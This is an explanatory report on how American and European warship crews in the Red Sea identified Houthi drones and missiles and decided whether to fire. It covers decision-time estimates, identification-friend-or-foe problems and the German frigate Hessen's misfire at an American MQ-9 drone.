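# How US and European Warships Decided to Fire on Houthi Drones and Missiles in the Red Sea, 2023–2025

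## The campaign, the weapons and the people in the combat information center

The Houthis are an Iran-backed armed movement from the north of Yemen that has held the capital, Sanaa, since 2014, along with much of the country's Red Sea coast. In October 2023, after the war in Gaza began, they started firing drones and missiles at Israel, then merchant ships, then the warships that came to protect those ships. They said they were acting to stop the war. Ships sailing between the Suez Canal and the Indian Ocean cross the Red Sea and pass through Bab el-Mandeb, a narrow strait with Yemen on one shore and Djibouti and Eritrea on the other. American and European warships spent months at a time within range of the Houthi launchers, and their crews had to decide whether to shoot down whatever flew toward them or the ships they were guarding.

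Authorization is a person's decision that a weapon may fire, made for one target or in advance for a whole class of targets. Most of what the public knows about how crews made these decisions comes from official statements, testimony and interviews with officers, some of them anonymous. The navies keep the radar recordings secret, along with most of the rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when and against what a ship may use force.

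### How the campaign went

On 19 October 2023, three weeks into what they had expected to be a routine deployment, the crew of the American destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles in ten hours. The U.S. Navy calls this the most intense combat by one of its warships since the Second World War. Land-attack missiles are for targets ashore, and the conflict-monitoring group ACLED dates the first Houthi operations against Israel to the same day. The crew was therefore probably shooting at weapons flying past the ship, which would mean that the decision to fire was about more than self-defense from the start.

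The attacks on shipping began a month later, on 19 November, when Houthi fighters seized the cargo ship Galaxy Leader. They held its crew hostage for more than a year. According to the White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025), Carney's crew shot down three drones on 3 December while answering distress calls and 14 more on the 16th, and the Houthis fired anti-ship ballistic missiles at another destroyer, USS Gravely, on the 30th.

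The United States responded with several operations at once, under different authorities. Operation Prosperity Guardian, which began in December 2023, was multinational and defensive. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, then commander of the US Fifth Fleet, described the arrangement in August 2024 at a CSIS event, *Preserving the Free Flow of Commerce in the Red Sea and Beyond* (2024). More than 20 countries had joined Prosperity Guardian, which an Italian captain was then leading, and much of its work was reassuring shipping companies and informing them of the threat. American escorts of merchant ships ran under a purely American authority called Operation Sentinel. American and British forces also struck Houthi launch sites and radars in Yemen, beginning on 12 January 2024, in an operation called Poseidon Archer. Wikoff stressed that these strikes had nothing to do with Prosperity Guardian.

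In February 2024 the European Union started its own mission, Operation Aspides. Its frigates escort merchant ships and shoot down drones and missiles that attack them, but do not strike Yemen. Wikoff described it as parallel to the American-led effort and in many ways complementary.

None of this stopped the attacks. By June 2024 the Houthis had clearly targeted more than 50 vessels, according to *The US Navy is in its longest sea battle since World War II*, an Associated Press report published by The Christian Science Monitor. About 1,000 ships a month were passing through Bab el-Mandeb that summer, down from about 2,000, by Wikoff's figures. Totals for the first year and a half vary with what each source counts. ACLED lists more than 520 attacks, with at least 176 ships targeted and 155 strikes on Israeli territory. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, reports more than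 100 vessels attacked. The gap may come from near misses and failed launches, but neither figure comes with enough detail to be sure.

In February 2025 US forces took over Prosperity Guardian's patrols and information sharing. On 15 March they began a much heavier bombing campaign, Operation Rough Rider. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told the Senate that it lasted 52 days, according to Fabey's *CENTCOM official notes US naval freedom of navigation in Red Sea*. British forces joined the campaign on 29 April, bombing buildings south of Sanaa. The defence secretary, John Healey, told the House of Commons that the Houthis made drones there of the type they used against ships (Parallel Parliament, *UK Airstrike*, 2025).

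President Trump announced a truce on 6 May 2025. The Houthis would stop attacking American warships and American-flagged merchant ships, and the United States would stop bombing the Houthis. The truce did not cover other countries' ships. In early July the Houthis attacked two merchant ships within 48 hours and sank both, using small boats and explosive drone boats against the first. The Soufan Center wrote that the assault had shattered the ceasefire. Two weeks later the Congressional Research Service (2025) wrote that the truce had held. The second view fits the terms of the truce better, since no American ship had come under fire.

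The Houthis stopped attacking ships after the Gaza peace plan took effect on 10 October 2025, according to CARNET's *Red Sea crisis*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. In late 2026 they were fighting Saudi Arabia. Ynetnews' *US-Houthi talks focus on Red Sea shipping and Bab el-Mandeb* (2026) reported that they had pledged to keep the truce with Washington. French frigates were still escorting convoys through the strait under Aspides at that time.

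No public record shows a Houthi weapon hitting an American or European warship. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), an anonymous former destroyer commander called that "lucky". The Houthis claimed two attacks within 24 hours on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the spring of 2025, and the House Republican Policy Committee noted no reported damage to any American ship. In October 2025 a British fighter shot down a drone on its way to the carrier HMS Prince of Wales. In October 2026 a French frigate shot down a ballistic missile near a Belgian minehunter. *French FREMM frigate shoots down ballistic missile near Belgian minehunter* (Charpentreau, 2026) reports no damage, and nobody has publicly said who launched the missile.

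The statement does not cover every navy. On 17 August 2026 the Houthis said they had successfully targeted a Saudi landing ship with ballistic missiles, which Naharnet's *Yemen's Houthis say targeted Saudi military vessel in Red Sea* (2026) reports without confirmation. The statement also covers only hits. A government would struggle to hide a strike on a destroyer with some 300 people aboard, but it could easily keep quiet about a near miss. Harm from friendly fire is excluded too, most notably the cruiser USS Gettysburg's shootdown of an American jet in December 2024.

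### What flew at the ships

The three relevant kinds of airborne weapon differ most in how long a crew has between detecting one and being hit by it.

A one-way attack drone is a slow, cheap uncrewed aircraft that destroys itself on its target. The one aimed at HMS Prince of Wales flew at about 115 mph and 1,000 feet, according to BriefTea's *RAF reveals Typhoon downed Houthi drone aimed at Prince of Wales*, a short digest of a BBC report. Because the curve of the earth blocks radar, an antenna 15 meters above the water can detect an object at that height from no more than about 55 miles away. The drone would take nearly half an hour to cover that distance, which is a rough upper limit on the warning a ship would get. Real warning is often shorter, because a small drone returns a weak echo and can fly lower.

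An anti-ship cruise missile has a jet or rocket engine and flies low over the sea, typically at a little under the speed of sound. At five meters above the waves, it comes over the ship's radar horizon only about 15 miles out, which leaves the crew roughly a minute and a half before impact. An aircraft overhead can spot the missile much earlier and pass its position to the ship over Link 16, the data network that allied ships and aircraft share, so the crew can learn of the missile before the ship's own radar detects it.

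Anti-ship ballistic missiles pose the opposite problem. They climb high and then fall on the ship at several times the speed of sound. Radar can detect them early because they fly so high, sometimes soon after launch, but the flight from Yemen to a ship offshore takes only a few minutes, and the crew has to work out where the missile will come down before firing at it. The Houthis are the first known to have fired one in combat.

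The Houthis also used explosive boats and at least one underwater drone, and they combined different types of weapons in the same attack. During one attack on 9 January 2024, American and British warships and jets from an American carrier shot down 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and a ballistic missile. A crew facing that mixture has half an hour to respond to one object on its screen and ninety seconds to respond to another.

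### From long-range missile to gun

Warships meet these weapons in layers, so that whatever gets past one has to pass the next. From the outside in, they are roughly these:

- Fighter jets, if an aircraft carrier is near enough. They can reach drones and cruise missiles long before a ship's own weapons do.
- Long-range missiles. American destroyers and cruisers carry the SM-2 and SM-6, which reach about 100 miles or more, and some carry the SM-3, which meets ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. Wikoff confirmed that ships in the region had used all of them. The European counterpart is the Aster 30, with which the French frigate Alsace shot down three ballistic missiles on 21 March 2024.
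- Shorter-range missiles, such as the American Evolved Sea Sparrow and the Aster 15, for targets within 20 or 30 miles.
- The main gun, good for a few miles against aircraft. Carney's crew used its 5-inch gun on the first day, and the French frigate Languedoc shot down a drone with its gun in October 2026.
- Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that serves as an American ship's last defense at about a mile.

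Ships also carry jammers and decoys, which lead a missile astray without destroying it.

The choice of layer is partly a choice of when to fire. A crew that waits to use the gun on a slow drone saves a missile and gets several more minutes to identify the drone, but gives up most of its chances to try again if the gun misses.

### Who does what in the combat information center

Modern warship crews make firing decisions in the combat information center, a dim room inside the hull where, by Ziezulewicz's account, between 10 and 20 people are on watch at any time. The Royal Navy calls it the operations room. On American destroyers and cruisers, the equipment there is part of Aegis, the combat system that links radar, computers and missiles.

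The captain is responsible for every shot and can take over any decision. But attacks came at all hours for months, and the captain could not be in the room for all of them, so the captain delegates. The tactical action officer runs the room during a watch and may fire on the captain's behalf within set limits. The air-defense watchstanders work under that officer. They track everything in the sky, flag incoming missiles and pass approved firing orders to the ship's weapons. Others on the same watch track surface vessels, listen for submarines and compare radio and radar signals with what the ship's own radar shows. The team also talks constantly to other ships, aircraft and the bridge, which turns the ship to give it the best chance against an attack. A retired cruiser captain told Ziezulewicz that everyone wears a headset, typically with a different circuit in each ear.

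In a carrier strike group, a cruiser usually serves as headquarters for the group's air defense, and the cruiser's watch has to agree with the other ships on what each object is.

Crews train together for months before a deployment, but their members change because sailors rotate to new postings on individual schedules. The former destroyer commander said it was "a miracle" to keep one team together from basic training to deployment. He also said the systems in the combat information center regularly go down. Both remarks reflect one officer's experience.

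### The steps of an engagement

The radar first has to detect a drone heading for a convoy, which is difficult in hot, sandy air. The former commander described false returns that look like something coming at the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. He said watchstanders clear so many of these that they "could end up dropping a missile" along with them.

If the object is real and keeps returning an echo, it becomes a track, which is an object that the ship's sensors follow, with a number, a course and a label such as friendly, unknown or hostile. The watch then has to identify it and settle the label. This is harder with drones. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that he knows at once what a missile from Yemen is, while drones "just act like airplanes". The captain or the tactical action officer then authorizes the shot, either directly or through a rule that one of them approved earlier.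 After firing, the crew checks whether the track has disappeared or broken up, or whether it needs a second missile. There is usually time to check and shoot again at a drone. There may not be time if the target is a cruise missile that the radar found at 15 miles, so a crew may fire two missiles at once and check afterwards.

Associated Press reporters who visited the destroyer USS Laboon wrote that sailors at times had only seconds to confirm a launch, confer with other ships and open fire.

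Because attacks can happen quickly, human control over firing takes three forms. In the first, a person approves each shot by looking at one track and ordering one engagement. In the second, a person supervises an automatic mode, in which the combat system or gun fires at objects that meet preset criteria unless somebody stops it. In the third, the crew sets criteria in advance. Aegis crews do this with doctrine statements, which are rules that tell the system how to label or engage objects of a stated kind. If such a rule covers firing, the crew may have made its judgment about a target hours or days before the target appears.

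These forms overlap. Somebody chose the criteria for every automatic mode, so supervision always includes some decision made in advance. A doctrine statement can also just label a track and leave the decision to fire to a person. In practice, the forms differ in whether anyone still has time to act on what they see. When a drone is half an hour away, a tactical action officer can ask for a second opinion before approving a single shot. A cruise missile flying just under the speed of sound crosses the last mile, which Phalanx defends, in about six seconds. In that time, a person supervising the gun in automatic mode has to notice a mistake, accept that it is one and stop the gun.

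## How many seconds a crew has to decide

No navy appears to have published a second-by-second record of a Red Sea engagement, but some geometry and a few assumptions give a rough idea of how long a crew had. Start with the time between detecting a weapon and impact. Subtract the time it takes to form a track and identify it, then the time the ship's own missile (the interceptor) needs to reach the target, then enough time to fire again if it misses. Whatever remains is available for the decision:

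time to decide = time to impact − tracking and identification − interceptor flight − margin for a second shot

The times being subtracted depend mostly on physics, equipment and training, and a crew can't shorten them much during an attack. If the radar detects a missile ten seconds late, the crew has ten fewer seconds to decide, unless it gives up its second shot.

### The arithmetic for three weapons

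For a missile flying low over the sea, the time to impact depends on the distance to the radar horizon:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in meters

The sum adds the distance from the antenna to the horizon and the distance from the horizon to the missile. The constant would be 3.57 if radar waves traveled in straight lines, but the atmosphere normally bends them slightly downward, so they reach a little further.

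A radar antenna 15 meters above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 meters from at most about 25 km away. At 300 meters per second, the missile covers that distance in 84 seconds. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* gives about 32 km for an antenna at 30 meters and the same missile, which adds 22 seconds.

Getting from 84 seconds to a decision time takes more inputs, and the real values are secret. These are round numbers for illustration:

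- The crew needs 25 seconds to form a firm track and identify it.
- The interceptor leaves the ship 3 seconds after the order and averages 900 meters per second.
- The crew wants to hit the missile at least 3 km away, because wreckage can keep flying and strike the ship.
- Seeing whether the first shot worked and launching another takes 8 seconds.

The time available to decide can be calculated backwards from the last acceptable hit. The second interceptor has to launch when the missile is 4 km away, since the interceptor covers three kilometers while the missile covers one. The first interceptor should hit eight seconds before that launch, when the missile is 6.4 km away. The crew therefore has to order the first shot when the missile is about 9.4 km away, 31 seconds before it would hit the ship. This leaves 84 − 25 − 31 = 28 seconds to decide. If the crew gives up the second shot, it can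 wait until 16 seconds before the missile would hit, which leaves 43 seconds to decide.

Those are best-case results, because they assume the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon. If the radar first detects it at 15 km, impact is 50 seconds away. The ship has time for only one shot, and the crew has 9 seconds to decide whether to take it.

A loss of that size is realistic. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* reproduces data from 20 US Navy live-fire exercises in which conditions such as temperature, humidity and wind changed the range at which Aegis radars formed a track by as much as a factor of three to four. Some layers of air carry radar energy far past the horizon, while others leave gaps in which a missile goes undetected. Filipoff was writing about the 2016 missile attacks on American ships in the Red Sea, after which the Navy's tactical development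 center acknowledged that its best understanding of these effects had come from simulations and from exercises off Virginia and Southern California.

By the same formula, a crew has much longer to decide about a drone. Captain Pascal Forissier, who commanded the French frigate Provence in the Red Sea in November 2024, put the speed of Houthi drones at about 180 km/h, or 50 meters per second, in an interview with Duchêne, *Au cœur de l'action en mer Rouge*. A drone flying at 100 meters comes over the horizon 57 km away and takes 19 minutes to arrive. Even if its radar echo is too weak to detect until 20 km, the crew has 400 seconds. It could spend two minutes on identification, keep time for a second shot, and still have more than three minutes to decide. The crew has less margin if the drone is heading for a merchant ship a few miles away, because it must hit the drone before the drone reaches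 that ship.

The horizon hardly matters for a high-flying ballistic missile. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said his crew could see one "anywhere from one to two minutes out", according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, a transcript of a 60 Minutes broadcast from early 2024. In the same broadcast, Vice Admiral Cooper gave the speed as about 3,000 miles an hour (roughly 1,300 meters per second). With one minute of warning, the crew would have about 10 seconds to decide on a single shot. With two minutes, it would have about 18 seconds and could keep a second shot in reserve. These estimates assume that the missile keeps that speed and comes straight at the ship, that the interceptor averages 1,000 meters per second, that the crew wants a hit at least 15 km away, and that it needs 20 seconds to track the missile and predict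 where it will fall.

| Illustrative case | Time to impact at detection (s) | Tracking and identification (s) | Latest first order, before impact (s) | Left to decide (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile detected at 25 km, two shots | 84 | 25 | 31 | 28 |
| Cruise missile detected at 25 km, one shot | 84 | 25 | 16 | 43 |
| Cruise missile detected at 15 km, one shot | 50 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Drone detected at 20 km, two shots | 400 | 120 | 78 | 202 |
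| Ballistic missile two minutes out, two shots | 120 | 20 | 82 | 18 |
| Ballistic missile one minute out, one shot | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

The ballistic results are sensitive to the inputs. For example, accepting a hit at 10 km instead of 15 km adds nearly nine seconds to the one-minute case. All of these cases also involve a single object, but real attacks often included several.

### What the officers' figures measure

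The best-known figure for the decision is 9 to 15 seconds. When the 60 Minutes interviewer asked Cooper how long a ballistic missile takes to reach a ship after launch, he instead told her that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds to make a decision" about shooting it down. Smith said that his crew sees the missile one or two minutes out, which gives him the same 9 to 15 seconds to choose what to do. His account suggests that the figure covers only the captain's decision, after the watch has built the track and before the interceptor's flight.

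The officers' figure fits the table reasonably well, but the table's inputs are guesses, so the fit can show only that the figure is physically plausible. Cooper and Smith are also not two independent sources. They were from the same command and gave an identical range in the same broadcast, so they were probably repeating a figure that the Navy already used in briefings or training.

Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of USS Carney, gave slightly longer times for what sounds like much more work. When the ship came home in May 2024, he told reporters that dealing with a ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish, according to Nieberg's *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (2024). In that time, he said, the crew had to establish whether the missile was inbound and whether they could engage it where it was, and then make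 sure nobody was out on deck.

Oddly, the whole sequence on Carney took barely longer than the captain's share of it on Mason. Robertson may have been timing from a later point, when a track was already on the screen. Or many of Carney's engagements may have had no separate step for the captain. Robertson said he needed "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers, watch teams and the ship's systems because the threat was so fast. That would make sense if those officers often gave the order themselves, though he didn't say how often they did.

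The shortest figure comes from a survey reported in *Decision-Making and Cultural Factors in Combat* (Simoneau-Byrne, Saliou and colleagues, 2025). Officers from several navies, answering anonymously, described windows for defensive fire that were "often under 5–8 seconds". The figure covers drones and missiles together, and the paper does not define when the window opens or closes. A crew has more than five seconds to respond to a drone detected 20 km away, so the figure could be the time for the final order, or the time left when somebody notices an object late. The officers were also giving impressions from memory, which may differ noticeably from the times recorded in their ships' logs.

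The crew of HMS Diamond, a British destroyer, had two minutes to react from the first report of a launch, according to the BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks*. In a podcast quoted in Forces News' *The largest Houthi attack to date in the Red Sea*, Tom Sharpe, a former Royal Navy commander, said he had calculated 30 seconds' notice of a ballistic missile traveling at 2,000 miles an hour. At that speed a missile covers about 27 km in 30 seconds, which is close to the distance at which a ship's radar can first detect a sea-skimming missile. Radar can detect a missile high above the horizon from farther away, so 30 seconds seems too short for a ballistic missile. Smith's account and the BBC's both point to a minute or more.

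Some official descriptions are too vague to use as measurements. After Diamond shot down its first missile in April 2024, its captain, Commander Peter Evans, praised the crew for reacting "in a split second", according to the Royal Navy's *HMS Diamond shoots down a Houthi missile* (2024). The Royal Navy's *HMS Diamond recognised by US Navy* (2025) says each of the ship's actions lasted "a matter of seconds", after many hours on watch.

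None of these figures comes with a published breakdown, probably because one would let the Houthis work out how far away a ship detects a missile and how late its crew can still fire. They could then plan attacks around both. Robertson would not even tell reporters which weapons his crew had used against particular threats.

### Where extra seconds come from

Most ways of giving a crew more time involve learning about the weapon earlier. Forissier said that French crews relied on a specialized early-warning system for ballistic missiles. He didn't say who ran it or how much notice it gave. When word of a launch reached Diamond, somebody blew a whistle and shouted "fireball", and the crew began following the missile's path.

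BBC reporters were in the operations room one evening when a Houthi missile set off the ship's alarm at 20:35. The crew went to red, the highest level of air warning, then lowered it to yellow and then white as they tracked the missile, because it was not a direct threat to the ship. The Houthis fired three more that night, none of them a direct threat. Two minutes had been enough for the crew to decide not to fire, though a crew can get that decision wrong too. Without the early notice, they might have had to either fire a missile costing more than £1 million at something that was going to miss, or wait to see whether it would hit them.

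Radar height matters most for detecting cruise missiles early. An aircraft at 7,500 meters has a radar horizon of about 370 km for a missile at 5 meters, although its radar may well lose such a small target among reflections from the sea. If the aircraft detects the missile 100 km from the ship and passes the track over Link 16, the crew has more than five minutes instead of 84 seconds. Another warship 20 km closer to the launcher can add about 67 seconds. Neither the aircraft nor the second warship helps as much near Bab el-Mandeb. The strait is about 20 miles wide, so a missile fired across its full width arrives in under two minutes even if the crew detects it at launch.

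The Houthis' reconnaissance drones also gave some warning. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group around USS Dwight D. Eisenhower, said in the 60 Minutes broadcast that his ships would detect a drone and come under missile attack five or ten minutes later. His staff concluded that the Houthis were using the drones to improve their aim. Crews that had learned this pattern could get ready when they saw a drone loitering nearby. Miguez did not say how often such drones appeared without an attack following, so it is hard to know how reliable this warning was.

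American crews also changed their radar settings to detect drones better. Captain Marvin Scott, who led Eisenhower's air group, described the change to Janes in June 2024 but gave no ranges. Because drones fly more slowly than cruise missiles, each extra kilometer of detection range gives a crew 20 more seconds against a drone but only about 3 against a cruise missile. The French navy worked on identification instead, and within a few months it fitted several ships with a camera system called PASEO so that crews could tell from further away what kind of object they were looking at.

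Preparation removes some steps from the sequence. Diamond's crew put the upper decks out of bounds before the ship entered the most dangerous waters, which took care of one item on Robertson's list, checking that nobody was outside when a missile launched. The crew had also primed the main missiles and changed into fire-resistant overalls.

Captains can settle parts of the decision beforehand too. Carney's crew learned over several months that some targets flew predictably enough for the 5-inch gun, so they had less to work out when another appeared. If the captain has already told the tactical action officer which kinds of track to fire on, the officer only has to judge whether a new track is one of them. This probably saves more time than anything else a crew can do on its own, but the captain has to anticipate the cases where the general rule would be wrong.

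A crew can still have very little time to decide. In January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024).

### What a person can judge in ten seconds

The US Navy began studying how officers make these decisions after the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, mainly studied captains and tactical action officers defending a single ship near a coast, with many ambiguous aircraft nearby.

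The officers rarely weighed options. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that 87% of what they did to assess a situation was matching it to something they had met before, and another 12% was building a new explanation for evidence that didn't fit. When choosing what to do, they picked a known tactic that suited the rules of engagement 94% of the time.

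Psychologists call this recognition-primed decision-making, a theory they developed largely by studying firefighting commanders. An experienced person recognizes the kind of situation, thinks of a response that usually works, and imagines how it would play out this time. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe it as highly efficient for decisions that take between several seconds and a minute or two. Every missile case in the table falls in that range. So ten seconds is not absurdly short for a trained officer if the situation is familiar.

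Robertson said that most of his crew's anxiety came after the first engagement, when they had not yet learned what was normal for the attacks. By the time they got home, officials credited them with 51 engagements of Houthi weapons. The crew could probably do more with ten seconds in the spring than in October. Drills can provide some of the same familiarity. Forissier credited his sailors' performance partly to reflexes they had rehearsed many times before deploying, and the officers in the survey by Simoneau-Byrne and colleagues thought experience and simulated drills improved the accuracy of reactions more than purely technical training did.

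Experienced teams in the Navy's simulations also made recognition errors. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one track's actions to another. Some kept their first view of a track through the whole exercise, whatever they learned later. Hutchins and colleagues add that most of the recorded errors were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures or to follow the rules of engagement. The results show the kinds of mistake that experienced officers make when they are short of time, but they don't give an error rate for the Red Sea, because the researchers made the scenarios stressful on purpose and the teams used 1990s displays.

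Better displays can recover some of that time. Morrison and colleagues had eight expert teams run two scenarios with their usual equipment alone and two with an experimental display added, which showed each track's history graphically and prompted officers about planned responses. With the new display, the teams sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the important contacts early, and took more defensive action against imminent threats. Officers who tried early versions said they wanted access to the raw data before deciding to engage. A display showing only an instruction to fire would have been faster to read, but officers could not have checked whether the instruction was right.

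A few seconds can matter even for reading a symbol. *A Study on the Intuitive Design of Target Search Tasks* describes a laboratory experiment in which people answered questions about target icons by pressing one of two keys. With two seconds, one group was right 98% of the time about speed, 73% about height and about 55% about threat level, close to guessing. With six seconds, people got almost everything right. The task was much simpler than standing watch on a warship, but the results suggest that the gap between the survey's five seconds and Cooper's fifteen could matter.

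Ten seconds is probably enough to check a ballistic missile properly. Robertson's questions all have yes-or-no answers that a good display can show, and no airliner or friendly jet falls toward a ship at 3,000 miles an hour. An object approaching at 300 meters per second is harder to identify, because a fighter jet can fly at that speed too. Ten seconds leaves little time to ask another ship about it or wait to see whether it turns. The officer has to rely on what the watch has already found out, including any label someone gave the track a minute earlier.

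## Telling an attacker from a friendly or civilian aircraft

Crews rarely see the thing they are about to shoot at. They see a symbol on a screen, and they choose its label from whatever evidence they can gather about the object behind it:

- Speed, height and course, which the radar measures directly. An object flying at 50 meters per second is not a cruise missile, and one at 10,000 meters on an airline route is probably an airliner.
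- Origin. A track that first appears over the Houthi-held coast is more suspicious than one that came from a carrier.
- The reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Airliners answer a civilian version of the question.
- Electronic emissions. A warship's receivers pick up radars and radios, and a fighter's radar has a different signal from the seeker in a missile's nose. A cheap drone that steers by satellite navigation may transmit nothing.
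- Flight plans. Airlines file their routes, and military headquarters list the flights they expect each day.
- Reports from others. Friendly aircraft on Link 16 broadcast their own positions, and ships on the network pass each other tracks and labels. The watch can also ask by voice, calling a headquarters or the aircraft itself.

NATO crews sum all this up on a scale that runs from friend through neutral and unknown to suspect and hostile.

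A correct reply to the military code is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because the Houthis can't easily fake it. Silence is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. An attack drone doesn't reply, but neither does a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken or switched off. Because attackers don't identify themselves, warship crews often judge an aircraft hostile by ruling out friendly explanations.

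### One track through "hook and look"

Suppose a destroyer's screen shows an unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying at 340 knots toward the aircraft carrier. The tactical action officer "hooks" the track, selecting its symbol to bring up its details, and considers what it could be. The former destroyer commander who gave Ziezulewicz this example said his first thought would be an F/A-18, the carrier's main fighter jet, and he expected the ship's other systems to confirm that soon. Typically the watch would send an IFF query, check whether a jet was reporting that position over Link 16, and ask whether the carrier was expecting one back.

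If the answers agree, the track is marked as friendly. If no reply comes, the watch can ask again, call the aircraft by radio, check flight plans and ask other ships. A nearby fighter may be able to fly over and look.

The label also has to stay on the right object. In the commander's example, a Houthi drone then appears at the same bearing and range as the jet, perhaps somewhat lower. Either the radar system or a watchstander may "swap tracks", putting the jet's label on the drone and the drone's label on the jet. The radar receives new echoes on each sweep, and software matches each echo to the track it most plausibly continues. When two objects are close together, the software can match their echoes to the wrong tracks.

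The commander said crews therefore train to "hook and look and verify and interrogate again". He called this hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with 15, and harder still with missiles and drones among them. If checking one aircraft took ten seconds, a watchstander working alone would need two and a half minutes to check 15. In that time, a jet flying at 340 knots would travel 26 km.

### Why missiles are easier than drones

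A missile fired from Yemen can be recognized as hostile by its speed, its origin over Houthi territory and its course toward a ship. Almost nothing friendly matches all three. Even an American Tomahawk, a cruise missile that also flies low and at a similar speed, travels in the opposite direction.

Drones overlap with friendly aircraft on nearly every measure. The active-duty officer who told Ziezulewicz that drones behave like airplanes added that "airplanes can be good or bad", and that the crews' screens were full of "gray zone contacts". Typical values show the problem:

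| | Cruise missile | Houthi attack drone | American MQ-9 drone | Returning carrier jet | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | about 300 | about 50 | 75–90 | about 175 | about 240 |
| Height | a few meters | often under 300 m | often several thousand meters | about 3,000 m | about 10,000 m |
| IFF reply | none | none | yes, unless switched off | yes, unless faulty | yes, civilian code |
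| Usual path | from Yemen toward a ship | from Yemen, sometimes circling | to and from Yemen, often circling | toward the carrier | along an airway |

The MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft for surveillance and strikes, is hard to tell from a Houthi drone by speed or origin. It is only a little faster than some Houthi drones, and it often flies over Yemen, so it can approach ships from the same direction on its way back. Commanders publicly gave origin as one of their main reasons for shooting. EUNAVFOR Aspides' *Warship shot down 2 UAVs* describes two drones that the German frigate Hessen shot down on 27 February 2024 as coming from Houthi-controlled territory. TWZ's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* quotes US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, using much the same words about five drones that evening.

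### Sand, habit and forced labels

Some radar tracks have no object behind them. The former commander blamed sand in the air for much of this clutter, including the 780-knot false returns. These appear as long lines on the radar, and crews call them "leaders". Aegis filters out some of the clutter, but the crew has to adjust the settings for the ship's exact location, the sand, the temperature and atmospheric conditions. Strict settings keep false tracks from filling the screen but may also hide a real missile.

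Watchstanders face the same choice when they decide what to ignore. If sand causes nearly every leader, dismissing the next one is reasonable, but after a few weeks this becomes a habit that could let a real missile through. Waiting to see whether the line vanishes is a poor remedy, because a real object at 780 knots would cover the 25 km from the radar horizon in about a minute.

On 6 April 2024, a false indication kept one watch aboard Hessen busy, and a ballistic missile attack came just after the next watch had taken over, according to marineforum's *A (no longer quite so) new threat to the fleet?*. The new watch reacted without delay. It is impossible to know whether the earlier watch would have been slower.

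Ships also have to agree on what each track is. One crew may think track 1234 is a friendly F/A-18 while another thinks it is a hostile drone. The former commander said a label can be forced through Link 16 "regardless of somebody disagreeing with it or not". This is useful because ships that can't agree on a label may leave an attacker alone or fire on a friendly aircraft. But if the forced label is wrong, it replaces the right one on every screen, including that of the crew with the best view. Faults in both IFF and Link 16 later played a part in the cruiser Gettysburg's shootdown of an American jet.

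The commander, who was following events in the Red Sea from afar, described how identification can go wrong but gave no count of how often it had done so there. Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer, told Ziezulewicz that crews were "by and large" handling their engagements correctly, but he also had no published error rate to rely on.

### The frigate Hessen fires on an American drone

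The German air-defense ship Hessen, which has a radar that can detect aircraft up to 400 km away, reached the Red Sea on the weekend of 24 February 2024. According to the defense ministry, the crew detected a drone they could not identify on the evening of 26 February and fired two SM-2 missiles at it. Both missiles missed the drone, which was an American MQ-9.

Sources disagree on when a German frigate accidentally fired at an American drone. A German briefing to parliament gives 24 February, but an American official quoted in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) said it was 27 February. *German warship accidentally fires at U.S. drone over Red Sea* (Schogol, 2024), which also reports the American confirmation, gives the same date as the German ministry.

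The crew had received no IFF signal and had contacted allies. The parliamentary briefing quoted in marineforum's *"Hesse" on fire* (2024) mentions an unsuccessful "call procedure for identification", probably a radio call to whoever was flying the drone. At least 15 merchant ships were nearby, so the captain had to consider their safety as well as his own frigate's. Vice Admiral Jan Christian Kaack, the head of the German Navy, said the crew had clearly classified the drone as hostile and had consulted the command before firing. B2's *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted* (2024) quotes him as saying, "I would have acted exactly the same way".

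What the allies answered is the most important detail, and the accounts conflict:

- The defense minister, Boris Pistorius, said only that efforts to identify the drone "were unsuccessful", according to DW's *German navy almost shot down US drone over Red Sea* (2024).
- His ministry said the crew fired after none of its allies had reported a drone in the area, according to the news site SpaceWar.
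- The briefing to parliament has the crew informing allied ships and aircraft about the drone, which is not quite the same as asking whose it was.
- Liaison staff at Prosperity Guardian, the American-led operation, told the crew that the drone was not theirs, according to Naval News' *Missile Woes For German Navy Amid Red Sea Operation*.

The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* quotes the ministry's spokesman, Michael Stempfle, as saying that communications with allies "didn't work". TWZ quotes him as saying the same words about the missiles, so one of the two outlets probably misread him.

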